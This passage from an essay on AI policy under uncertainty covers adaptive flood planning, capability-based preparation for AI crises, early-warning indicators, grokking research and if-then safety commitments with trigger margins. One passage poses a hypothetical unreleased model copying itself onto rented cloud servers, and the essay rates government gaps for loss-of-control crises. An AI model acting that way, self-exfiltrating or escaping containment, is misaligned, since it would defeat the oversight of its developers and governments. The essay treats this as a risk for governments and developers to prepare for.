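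Raising the walls also makes the Barrier last longer. Brand and Haigh report that the Environment Agency needs to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer to leave enough time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open for higher tides, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

The agency checks indicators every five years, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people they protect, and it updates the plan every ten, as the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes, which included:

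- choosing the Barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade by 2040 instead of 2050, to allow enough time for planning and approval
- raising the defences upstream of the Barrier by 2050 instead of 2065
- allowing 10 to 15 years, instead of five, to plan the upgrades downstream.

Two of these three changes concern how long people take to plan and approve things. The original plan named two preferred options for the Barrier, but by 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, so the agency kept them all open. If it had committed to an option in 2012, it might have built something that no longer looked clearly best.

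The timetable may already need another change. The Environment Agency added a summary of a new monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page on 6 August 2026. Eleven days later, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti relayed a *Financial Times* report, in *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026), that Britain will have to replace the Barrier 20 years earlier than planned. The 2023 update required the chosen option to be working by 2070, so the new deadline is presumably 2050. The update also allowed 30 years between the choice and the deadline, so if all 30 are necessary, the agency should have chosen in 2020.

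AI would be harder to plan for in this way, because the warning may be much shorter than the time needed to respond. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to 70 per cent in eight months. When the warning is too short, a government has to do the slow work beforehand, such as passing laws that give it the authority to act and hiring inspectors, and leave only quick steps, such as issuing an order, until the warning comes.

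Regulators would also have to review AI rules far more often than they review a flood plan. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends reviewing and revising rules for new technologies on a schedule by default. It warns that companies may find ways around a rule, so regulators should prepare to cope with harms they fail to prevent. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies review their AI arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, and design them to work whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Nobody has tested this framework, but the short cycle seems about right. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every three and a half months, as METR estimated for recent models, it grows nearly elevenfold between annual reviews but less than doubles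 between quarterly ones. But each review makes the rules less predictable for companies and gives them another chance to lobby.

Showing that adaptive plans lead to better results is difficult. Haasnoot and colleagues cite an earlier argument that watching one plan cannot prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel, and London cannot run two plans at once on its only estuary. In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024) reviewed 238 papers and found that the approach was moving from theory into practice. They still saw problems with coordinating many organisations, and with long-term planning and funding.

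### Futures that nobody listed

The main objection to all of these methods is that they only test a plan against futures someone has imagined. Running a model 10,000 times doesn't help much, because every run varies the same few quantities. For example, a water model won't show what happens if hackers shut down the pumps unless someone has included that possibility.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's pandemic plans did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. They also note that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which probably excludes many of the AI crises that would need the longest preparation.

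One approach is to plan for the capabilities that many crises require. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and who could legally order the cloud company to shut the servers down. The ability to detect an incident, put an agency in charge, and order a shutdown could also help in other crises, including some that nobody has described.

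Mengesha and colleagues collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes. To avoid choosing only the most familiar ones, they set three yes-or-no questions for each class and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval.

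They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model, and listed 65 of them. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do to others.

| Type of crisis | Gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise |
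|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological threats involving AI | 38% |
| Cyberattacks involving AI | 36% |

Governments did better on biological threats and cyberattacks, where they could use existing institutions. Mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules the researchers tried. But mobilising institutions could decide the outcome in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. Coordination therefore seems to help a little in almost all scenarios, and containment a great deal in a minority of them.

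These results are very preliminary. The research team did the rating itself and had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. The choice of scenarios also affects which capabilities look important. In a similar American exercise, 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too. Preparing shared capabilities therefore reduces a plan's dependence on the list of futures but doesn't remove it.

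Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If this result holds up, it would make standing capacity look less attractive. A government that built half of the 12 might get much less than half the benefit. Even with all 12 in place, if each worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would all work together only about 54 per cent of the time. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with coordination, because naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and allied governments costs very little.

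### Exercises, emergency powers and incident reports

Governments can rehearse to find out whether capabilities work together. In December 2019, South Korean disease experts held an exercise about a family who caught an unexplained pneumonia after travelling to China. They worked on ways to identify and test for an unknown coronavirus, and the country's first covid case arrived the next month. The choice of scenario was lucky, but much of the preparation would have been useful against other new infections.

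An exercise achieves little if nobody fixes the problems it reveals. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by the time covid arrived. An AI exercise would probably achieve more if its organisers gave each weakness a named owner and a deadline, then repeated the exercise after the deadline.

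Some responses also need legal powers that would be dangerous in ordinary times, such as the power to make a cloud company switch off a customer's servers. A legislature can limit the danger by granting the power permanently but making every use of it expire. Putting an expiry date on the power itself would also limit the danger, but the power might be gone before anyone needed it. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a permanent power to make temporary emergency regulations. These lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

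An AI emergency order would also be safer if only the legislature could extend it. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents kept the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 in force for more than 45 years. Even with this rule, a government might use a two-week shutdown to punish a company it disliked, and the company might not recover. Quick court review would reduce this risk, though judges would need access to people who understood the technical evidence.

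A government can't use any of these powers if it doesn't hear about the incident. Mengesha and colleagues list reporting duties that took effect in California in January 2026 and in the European Union in August 2026, and one that will take effect in New York in January 2027. All of them depend on someone who receives the report being able to work out what happened and contain it.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on older reporting systems. International health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that people in different countries don't have to agree on what "serious" means during an emergency. AI incidents may be harder to classify. A model that copies itself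 but does nothing harmful afterwards could be a minor fault or the start of something much worse.

Mengesha also proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and public agencies would file plans for how they would respond to a set of scenarios. A public authority would compare the plans to find conflicts. For example, one developer might intend to move its customers to a rival's model during a shutdown, while the rival intends to shut down as well. Companies have reasons to resist, because a filed plan limits their later choices and may reveal their weaknesses to competitors. Mengesha suggests keeping the filings confidential and rewarding good ones, for instance with access to public computing power.

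### Preparing society for the change

AI could also put many people out of work before legislators agreed on how to help them. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically when unemployment, averaged over three months, rose at least half a percentage point above its low in the previous year. Sahm designed the payments for recessions, but they also suit a transition that nobody can forecast, because the government would not have to establish whether AI had caused the job losses.

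Automatic support can start when it isn't needed. In the summer of 2024, US unemployment passed Sahm's threshold without a recession, partly because more people had started looking for work. Support can also fail to start when people need it, since unemployment may hardly rise if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates or cutting pay. Payments designed for a recession are also temporary, and somebody whose occupation has disappeared may need several years of support. A government would probably need to watch wages and hiring as well as unemployment, and have a separate scheme ready for long-term losses.

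It would also need offices and computers able to pay people correctly. When covid closed American businesses in 2020, Congress wanted to replace a share of workers' lost wages, but many states' old computer systems could not calculate it quickly, so Congress settled on an extra $600 a week for everyone on unemployment benefits. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about two-thirds of those eligible could receive more than they had earned at work. Better computers would have been useful in any recession, whatever its cause.

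The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for this kind of preparation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think estimates of catastrophic risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and want governments to prefer measures that help across many futures. Like Winter and Bullock, they want more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour incident reporting and help for defenders who use AI to find security flaws. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and could let a single failure affect everyone.

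Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI very quickly, often without waiting for their employers. They also argued that AI which automates AI research could advance inside a few companies, where the slowness of other organisations would not hold it back. Events in 2026 gave each side some support. Mathematics changed within months, which is hard to reconcile with decades of gradual change, but by late in the year AI had not greatly affected GDP or employment.

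The two sides agree about much of the preparation. In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors wrote that transparency and auditing are beneficial and that governments must build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. They disagree most about measures that would help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing models openly, so that more people can use them for defence, but acknowledge that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. An open release cannot be undone, so the policy is much riskier if they are wrong about the pace of change.

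Resilience, like Popper's piecemeal approach, helps much less against permanent harms, such as losing control of AI. In the regret table, someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view would expect the loss from sudden progress to be well below 35 with standing capacity, while their critics would expect it to be far above 35.

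## Choosing indicators that move before the change

London can plan decades ahead because the sea rises slowly and the Environment Agency can measure it. Many other changes give little obvious warning. In Granovetter's square, for example, the number of rioters is zero until the first window breaks. Researchers have therefore looked for less obvious quantities that change earlier.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) gives three criteria for an early-warning indicator. There should be a reason to expect it to move before the kind of change in question. People should be able to detect the movement in time with the data they have. The indicator should also move more before a real change than when no change is coming. Many indicators that look good in theory fail to meet the third criterion.

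### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems as different as lakes, financial markets and the climate might give similar warnings before a sudden shift. The idea applies to tipping points, where a small further change in conditions moves a system abruptly from one stable state to another. A lake might stay clear for years as fertiliser washes into it, then quickly turn green.

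A ball resting in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. If the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually a nudge sends it over the edge. This lengthening of recovery is critical slowing down. Suppose x is a system's distance from its normal state, α is the rate at which it returns, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* gives the standard equation for small disturbances:

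dx = −αx dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise. It follows that

variance = σ²/2α, and autocorrelation = e^(−ατ).

Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles one taken a time τ earlier. If the noise strength σ is 1 and τ is one week, a fall in the recovery rate α from 1 to 0.1 per week raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can calculate both from past readings without knowing why the system is weakening, so they would be useful to a planner who can't forecast the change.

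Experiments on whole lakes gave the theory some support. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added large predators to a lake over three years, and warning signals appeared more than a year before its food web had finished changing. In a later experiment described by the University of Virginia, a team led by Michael Pace added nutrients to a lake and stopped when their measurements crossed preset limits. The algae soon declined, while another lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks ahead, which was enough time because the team controlled the nutrient supply and could stop it.

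### Missed collapses and false alarms

The theory assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's own recovery. A large shock can push a system out of even a very stable state, and *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) shows with simulations that purely random transitions have no early warning signals. Even gradual change may give no warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes fairly simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse. Researchers need detailed knowledge of a collapse's mathematical structure to know whether it will give warning, and the paper points out that they often get this knowledge only after the collapse.

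Signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) write in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that recovery also slows before some smooth, reversible changes. Changes in measurement can produce the same statistics, for example when newer records contain more data points than older ones. This would be a constant problem with AI, because researchers keep replacing old tests with harder ones.

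For a long time these false alarms were easy to overlook, because researchers often tested the signals on systems they already knew had collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a California criminal case in which an expert witness put the chance that a random person would match the suspect's description at less than 1 in 12 million. But in a city of millions, several people might match, so a match alone did not make the defendant's guilt almost certain. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

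Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations in constant conditions, with nothing pushing them towards collapse, and selected 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these had shown rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, which are used as warning signals of collapse. A population dies out by chance only after a run of bad luck, and for a while such a run looks much like slow recovery from a disturbance. Somebody who studied only the extinct populations would have wrongly concluded that these warning signals worked.

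Fairer tests of indicators include systems that did not change. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues examined plankton records from nine lakes and found that most indicators did no better than chance (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023). Few of the lakes' sudden shifts were the kind of tipping point described by the theory behind these indicators.

Proverbio and colleagues studied ten beehives in Italy, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, variance in hive temperature scored 0.53 at telling the two groups apart, and autocorrelation scored 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.66. In their simulations, the signals became statistically reliable only after about four years of data, too late to help a beekeeper save a colony this autumn. Ten hives is a small sample, but the simulations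 suggest that the poor scores weren't just bad luck.

There is little reason to expect critical slowing down in AI capabilities, because they have no normal level to return to after a disturbance. The theory may be more useful for institutions. Suppose a court can process 100 claims a week and usually receives 80. If 100 extra claims arrive at once, it clears the backlog in five weeks. If AI agents raise the usual number to 95, the same surge takes 20 weeks to clear, and at 99 it takes 100 weeks. Court managers could notice the slower recovery while the court was still keeping up in an ordinary week. They would get no warning of this kind if a new product tripled the number of claims overnight.

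### Hidden progress inside a neural network

A network's results can also change suddenly while something inside it has been changing steadily. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113), using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got these right but failed on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

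Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart to see how it adds. It converts each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the two rotations, using the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct one. With a single value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores for five different values.

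The network built this method long before its results improved. For the first 1,400 passes or so, it memorised the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually assembled the rotation method, though its results hardly changed. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the next phase, as the network lost the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the rotation method needs less weight than memorising does.

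To follow this process, the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training sums. The damage grew for about 8,000 passes before the jump. But they knew which frequencies to remove only because they had studied the finished network, and they said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Hempel and Oppenheim would have said that the premises for a prediction were not available in time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, says that researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier stages of training.

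### Predicting the jump in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made real forecasts of induction, with negative cases included. Induction is the ability of a language model to detect that a sequence is repeating and copy what came next the first time. Earlier research had shown that a component that looks back at the previous token forms first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the way through training. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

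Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten models of a wider design, and in nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. To check for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could never acquire the ability. The rule gave no false alarms at first, but in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it gave one for each of the ten models. These false alarms disappeared when the rule required a slight improvement in behaviour as well as the internal sign.

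Halving the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. A proportional rule worked better than a fixed gap. The ability tended to appear at about 1.19 times the step when the alarm sounded, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean the ability appears around step 5,950. This rule held for five new models trained with another learning rate.

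Howe doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models. Most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor. A developer also trains only one model at full size, so it can't measure how often the alarm would sound in models that never gain the ability. Howe suggests training some models that can't acquire it, for comparison. This seems worth developers' money, since they could do it at a smaller scale first.

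Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) looked for internal precursors in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, still far smaller than frontier models. It reports a precursor for a difficult logic task that the largest model could not do at all for the first 10,000 training steps, but none for easy tasks.

Training loss is easier to obtain, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that future research will identify the levels of loss at which abilities such as strategic planning appear. Giving the training curve to a language model does not yet produce reliable forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), no forecaster predicted individual training runs consistently better than assuming the latest score would not change. When a curve was flat,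 GPT-5.6 Sol still forecast an improvement in 81 per cent of its answers.

### How many alarms would be real?

Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose jumps in AI capability come in 5 per cent of quarters, and an alarm sounds before 90 per cent of them but also in 10 per cent of quiet quarters. In 400 quarters there would be 20 jumps, and the alarm would sound before 18 of them. It would also sound in 38 of the 380 quiet quarters. Only 18 of the 56 alarms would be real, or about one in three:

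share of alarms that are real = (0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

| Assumption | Alarms that are real | Jumps missed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 10% |
| The indicator catches every jump | 34% | 0% |
| False alarms in 2% of quiet quarters instead of 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Two independent indicators must both sound | 81% | 19% |
| Jumps come in only 1% of quarters | 8% | 10% |

Reducing false alarms therefore makes an alarm much more believable, while catching the last few jumps barely helps. Combining two indicators helps only if their errors are independent, and two AI benchmarks may well share a fault. The last row is a problem for planners because nobody knows how often AI capabilities jump.

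A statistically significant warning trend isn't necessarily evidence for a tipping point either. In a hypothetical example, Rietkerk and colleagues made such a trend about five times as likely without a tipping point as with one. Experts who had put the chance of a tipping point at one in three should have lowered it to about 9 per cent after seeing the trend.

With the original numbers, an alarm would sound about once every 21 months. A company that stopped all training for three months each time would lose a lot of work to false alarms, and its managers would probably start to ignore them. The first response should therefore be something reversible that disrupts little work, such as running more tests, tightening security or delaying a release by two weeks. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would raise the chance of a real jump from 32 to 81 per cent if it was positive, and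 lower it to 5 per cent if it was negative. A positive result would give the company much better reason to take a more disruptive step.

This depends on having time for the second test. If the harm would be permanent and could arrive within days, a one-in-three chance may be enough reason to take the expensive step immediately.

### Indicators for AI

No single indicator gives early warning of every kind of AI transition. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured the false-alarm rates of most of these indicators.

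| Indicator | Warning it can give | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Weeks or months before release; more if they measure separate steps of a task | High for realistic tests | Moderate: a developer can test weakly, or train on similar questions |
| Training loss | Early sign of a stronger base model, but not of which abilities it will have | Low for the developer | Moderate: the developer chooses the text and what to publish |
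| Share of AI research done by AI | Possibly months before progress accelerates | Moderate: requires records of who did what | High: companies can define "share" as they like |
| Incidents | Late for the first serious harm; earlier if minor ones come first | Low to count, high to investigate | High: companies can fail to look or report |
| Adoption | Late for new abilities, often early for effects on jobs and courts | Low to moderate | Low if surveys and payment records agree |

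Capability tests come closest to measuring what planners care about, but their results aren't always clear. In 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that a new model had reached one of the company's thresholds. Loss can reveal a change of pace, as METR found in OpenAI's figures.

The share of research done by AI needs careful interpretation, because research speeds up most as that share nears 100 per cent. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Moving from nothing to 50 per cent doubles the speed, and so does moving from 90 to 95 per cent. A planner should therefore track how much work still needs people, and measure it more often as it shrinks. Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's share to investors and understate it to regulators, so an auditor would need to see the underlying records.

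Incidents and adoption are more useful as indicators of changes in society than of changes inside a laboratory. A court could count AI-written claims each week and record how long it takes to clear a surge. The count is easy to make, but people can disguise who wrote a claim, whereas a growing backlog would be hard to hide.

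## Writing a trigger: condition, margin, response and deadline

An indicator helps much less if people wait until it moves to discuss how to respond. With a trigger, people decide the response beforehand. When a company publishes a trigger as a promise, people call it an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Anthropic built its first safety policy on this principle in 2023, and other developers followed.

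Holden Karnofsky gave the general account in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, after working on the idea with METR the year before. He is married to Anthropic's president, which he discloses in his later papers.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The condition assumes a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model meets the condition if its advice would give this user a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

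Nobody can run the experiment that would settle this, because it would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, using a microbe that can't spread between people. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a messaging service, find out where novices most need help, and build quick tests from the transcripts. The cheapest method is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Testers have to try hard to get a model's best performance, because a model that fails a test may pass it with different instructions, extra training or better tools.

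In this example, the response requires the company to reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice from the model, and to make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. Protecting the weights matters because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. To check the safeguard against determined users, the company can ask outsiders to try to break it and accept it only if they fail.

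Both safeguards must be in place by the time a model has the ability. If they are not ready, the company should not release or even store such a model, which probably means pausing development when tests show that the ability is close.

The paper is vaguest about who decides. It mentions company boards and outside audits, and predicts that the system will eventually need qualified auditors and regulation. It also allows early commitments to include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival without similar rules is close to building a more capable model.

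People who disagree about when an AI ability will arrive can still agree on a trigger. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects to pay for little more than tests, while someone who expects it next year gets safeguards. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, adds that such policies have led companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers can see that missing safeguards might later delay a new model. But small companies may struggle to meet the security requirements, which one person told Painter might occupy an entire team of 30.

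### Which abilities, and how good must the first version be?

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that might deserve a trigger:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to build far more damaging weapons of this kind
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
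- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable security flaws
- making professional persuasion much more effective for its cost
- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it.

To qualify, an ability had to create a plausible threat, require safeguards that are hard to prepare, and perhaps arrive fairly soon. Its description had to be clear enough to guide a demanding test. It also had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not meet the damage threshold, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky thought the case for extreme damage was weaker for the cyber abilities than for some of the others.

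He called the list a sketch. Six days later, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended publishing such sketches. He argued that thorough risk management for AI could take decades to develop, and companies were not delaying their products until it existed. They could treat a safety policy like software, releasing an imperfect version and improving it with use. He suggested critics should look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This seems right about first versions, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether they improved the policy or weakened it. Because governments can't revise laws as easily, he suggested they might require companies to publish their practices and undergo audits, while leaving the details to the companies.

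Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Karnofsky led the development of the new policy, which no longer implies that the company will pause if safeguards are late and specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability. It keeps thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, adds one for sabotage by AI models, and no longer mentions cyber operations. Six months later, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model came close to a critical cyber threshold.

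### Setting the margin

Safeguards take time to build, so a company that waits for the dangerous ability itself will be late. Karnofsky's first paper recommends leaving a buffer but doesn't say how large. If the ability doubles at a steady rate, a planner can calculate it. Let D be the dangerous level, T the doubling time, and L the time from the warning until the response works. Then

trigger level = D × 2^(−L/T).

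Suppose the response takes 8 months. If the measured ability doubles every 4 months, it will double twice in that time, so the trigger must be set at one quarter of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to 2 months, the ability will double four times, so the trigger must be set at one sixteenth of that level.

A company that left its trigger at one quarter of the dangerous level would then have only 4 months' warning. Its safeguards would be ready 4 months late, when the ability had reached four times the dangerous level. A fixed threshold therefore fails when progress accelerates. The halving of METR's estimated doubling time for time horizons, for example, would halve the warning from any fixed threshold on that scale.

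L has to include the time spent testing models and interpreting the results, as well as the building work. If the company tests its models every three months and takes another month to interpret the results, L is 12 months instead of 8. The trigger must then be set at one eighth of the dangerous level if the doubling time is 4 months, and at one sixty-fourth if it is 2 months. Almost any capable model might set off a trigger as low as one sixty-fourth.

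One remedy is to write the condition in months instead of as a score. If x is the current level, then

months left = T × log₂(D/x),

and the company acts when the months left fall to L. A model at one tenth of the dangerous level has about 13 months left if T is 4, but less than 7 if T is 2. Using the fastest doubling time seen in the past year would give some protection against acceleration. This works only if whoever applies the rule can see the acceleration. Outsiders learned of the change in OpenAI's training loss only about nine months after it began.

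It may be better to shorten the response. If a company has already built its safeguards and needs only 2 months to switch them on, the trigger can be set at 71 per cent of the dangerous level when T is 4 and at 50 per cent when T is 2. The company would still have to lower the trigger when progress sped up, but by much less, and it would depend less on knowing T.

D is harder to set. Nobody knows exactly how good a model's advice must be before a novice can build a weapon, and setting D twice too high uses up one doubling time of the warning. In a current proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety once a model reaches 205 on Epoch AI's capability index. ptd takes 210 as the level at which AI would beat top experts at virtually every mental task. By ptd's rough conversion, that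 five-point margin is only one doubling of METR's time horizon, or about three and a half months at the recent rate. Companies could probably move the computing power in that time, but safety researchers would have little time to use it. ptd admits that the demand is not enough, and chose it because companies might accept it.

### Abilities, incidents, resources and dates

A dangerous ability is the most direct condition for a trigger, but testing for one is expensive and the results can be disputed. Painter suggested that companies might also need conditions based on incident reports, or on how much their researchers use AI. An incident is hard to dispute and may persuade people who distrust tests. However, a trigger based on incidents comes too late if the first incident is the catastrophe, and it gives a company a reason not to look for incidents.

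Computing power and training cost are much easier to check, and a developer knows them before training starts. But they are poor measures of danger, and a limit written into law can soon be out of date, as the one in California's SB 1047 would have been. A resource trigger is probably most useful for deciding which developers must run the expensive tests.

A date makes a clear trigger because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on AI safety that six US companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Dates suit work that will be useful whatever happens, such as hiring auditors, but they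 are less suitable for safeguards against a particular ability, because progress may speed up while the date stays the same.

A rule can take effect when any one of several conditions occurs, but each added condition makes a false alarm more likely. If each of four independent conditions has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a quarter, the chance of at least one is about 19 per cent. Requiring all four would avoid this, but the response could not begin until the slowest condition had occurred.

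### Who has to prove what

Two companies can write the same threshold and behave quite differently if one acts when somebody shows that a model is dangerous and the other acts when nobody can rule out danger. The difference hardly matters while models are weak, because a model that fails an easy test almost certainly can't do something much harder, and both companies carry on. Once models pass the easy tests, the results no longer rule out danger, but they don't establish it either. The company that requires danger to be ruled out must then act, while the other may continue for a long time.

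Painter expected this problem in early 2025, a few months before Anthropic ran into it with one of its own thresholds. METR's RE-Bench tasks take a skilled person about eight hours. Models were already doing roughly as well on them as people did in their first two hours, and the best model passed the human experts by the end of the year.

Karnofsky proposed designing what he called limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no practical test could show that, so he argued that the company should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. He also thought a dangerous ability could probably never be ruled out completely, so a rule that demanded certainty would stop everything.

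The right burden of proof depends on what the response costs. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that the response would prevent, and C the cost of responding, then acting is worthwhile on average when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose H is 50. Extra security that costs 1 is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 2 per cent, while a pause that costs 20 is worthwhile only above 40 per cent. If the security works, a company could therefore reasonably tighten it when it can't rule out danger and pause only on stronger evidence. If only a pause would prevent the harm, and the harm would be far larger than 50, the company should pause on much weaker evidence.

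### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank discovered in 2020 how badly a precise trigger can work. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, its president wanted money that would go out with the first case of a new outbreak. In 2017 the bank sold $320 million of bonds to investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The bank would then give that money to poor countries. Agreements with insurers added $105 million. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

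- at least 12 weeks since it began
- at least 250 cases, with laboratories confirming more than 20 per cent of the total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as judged by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

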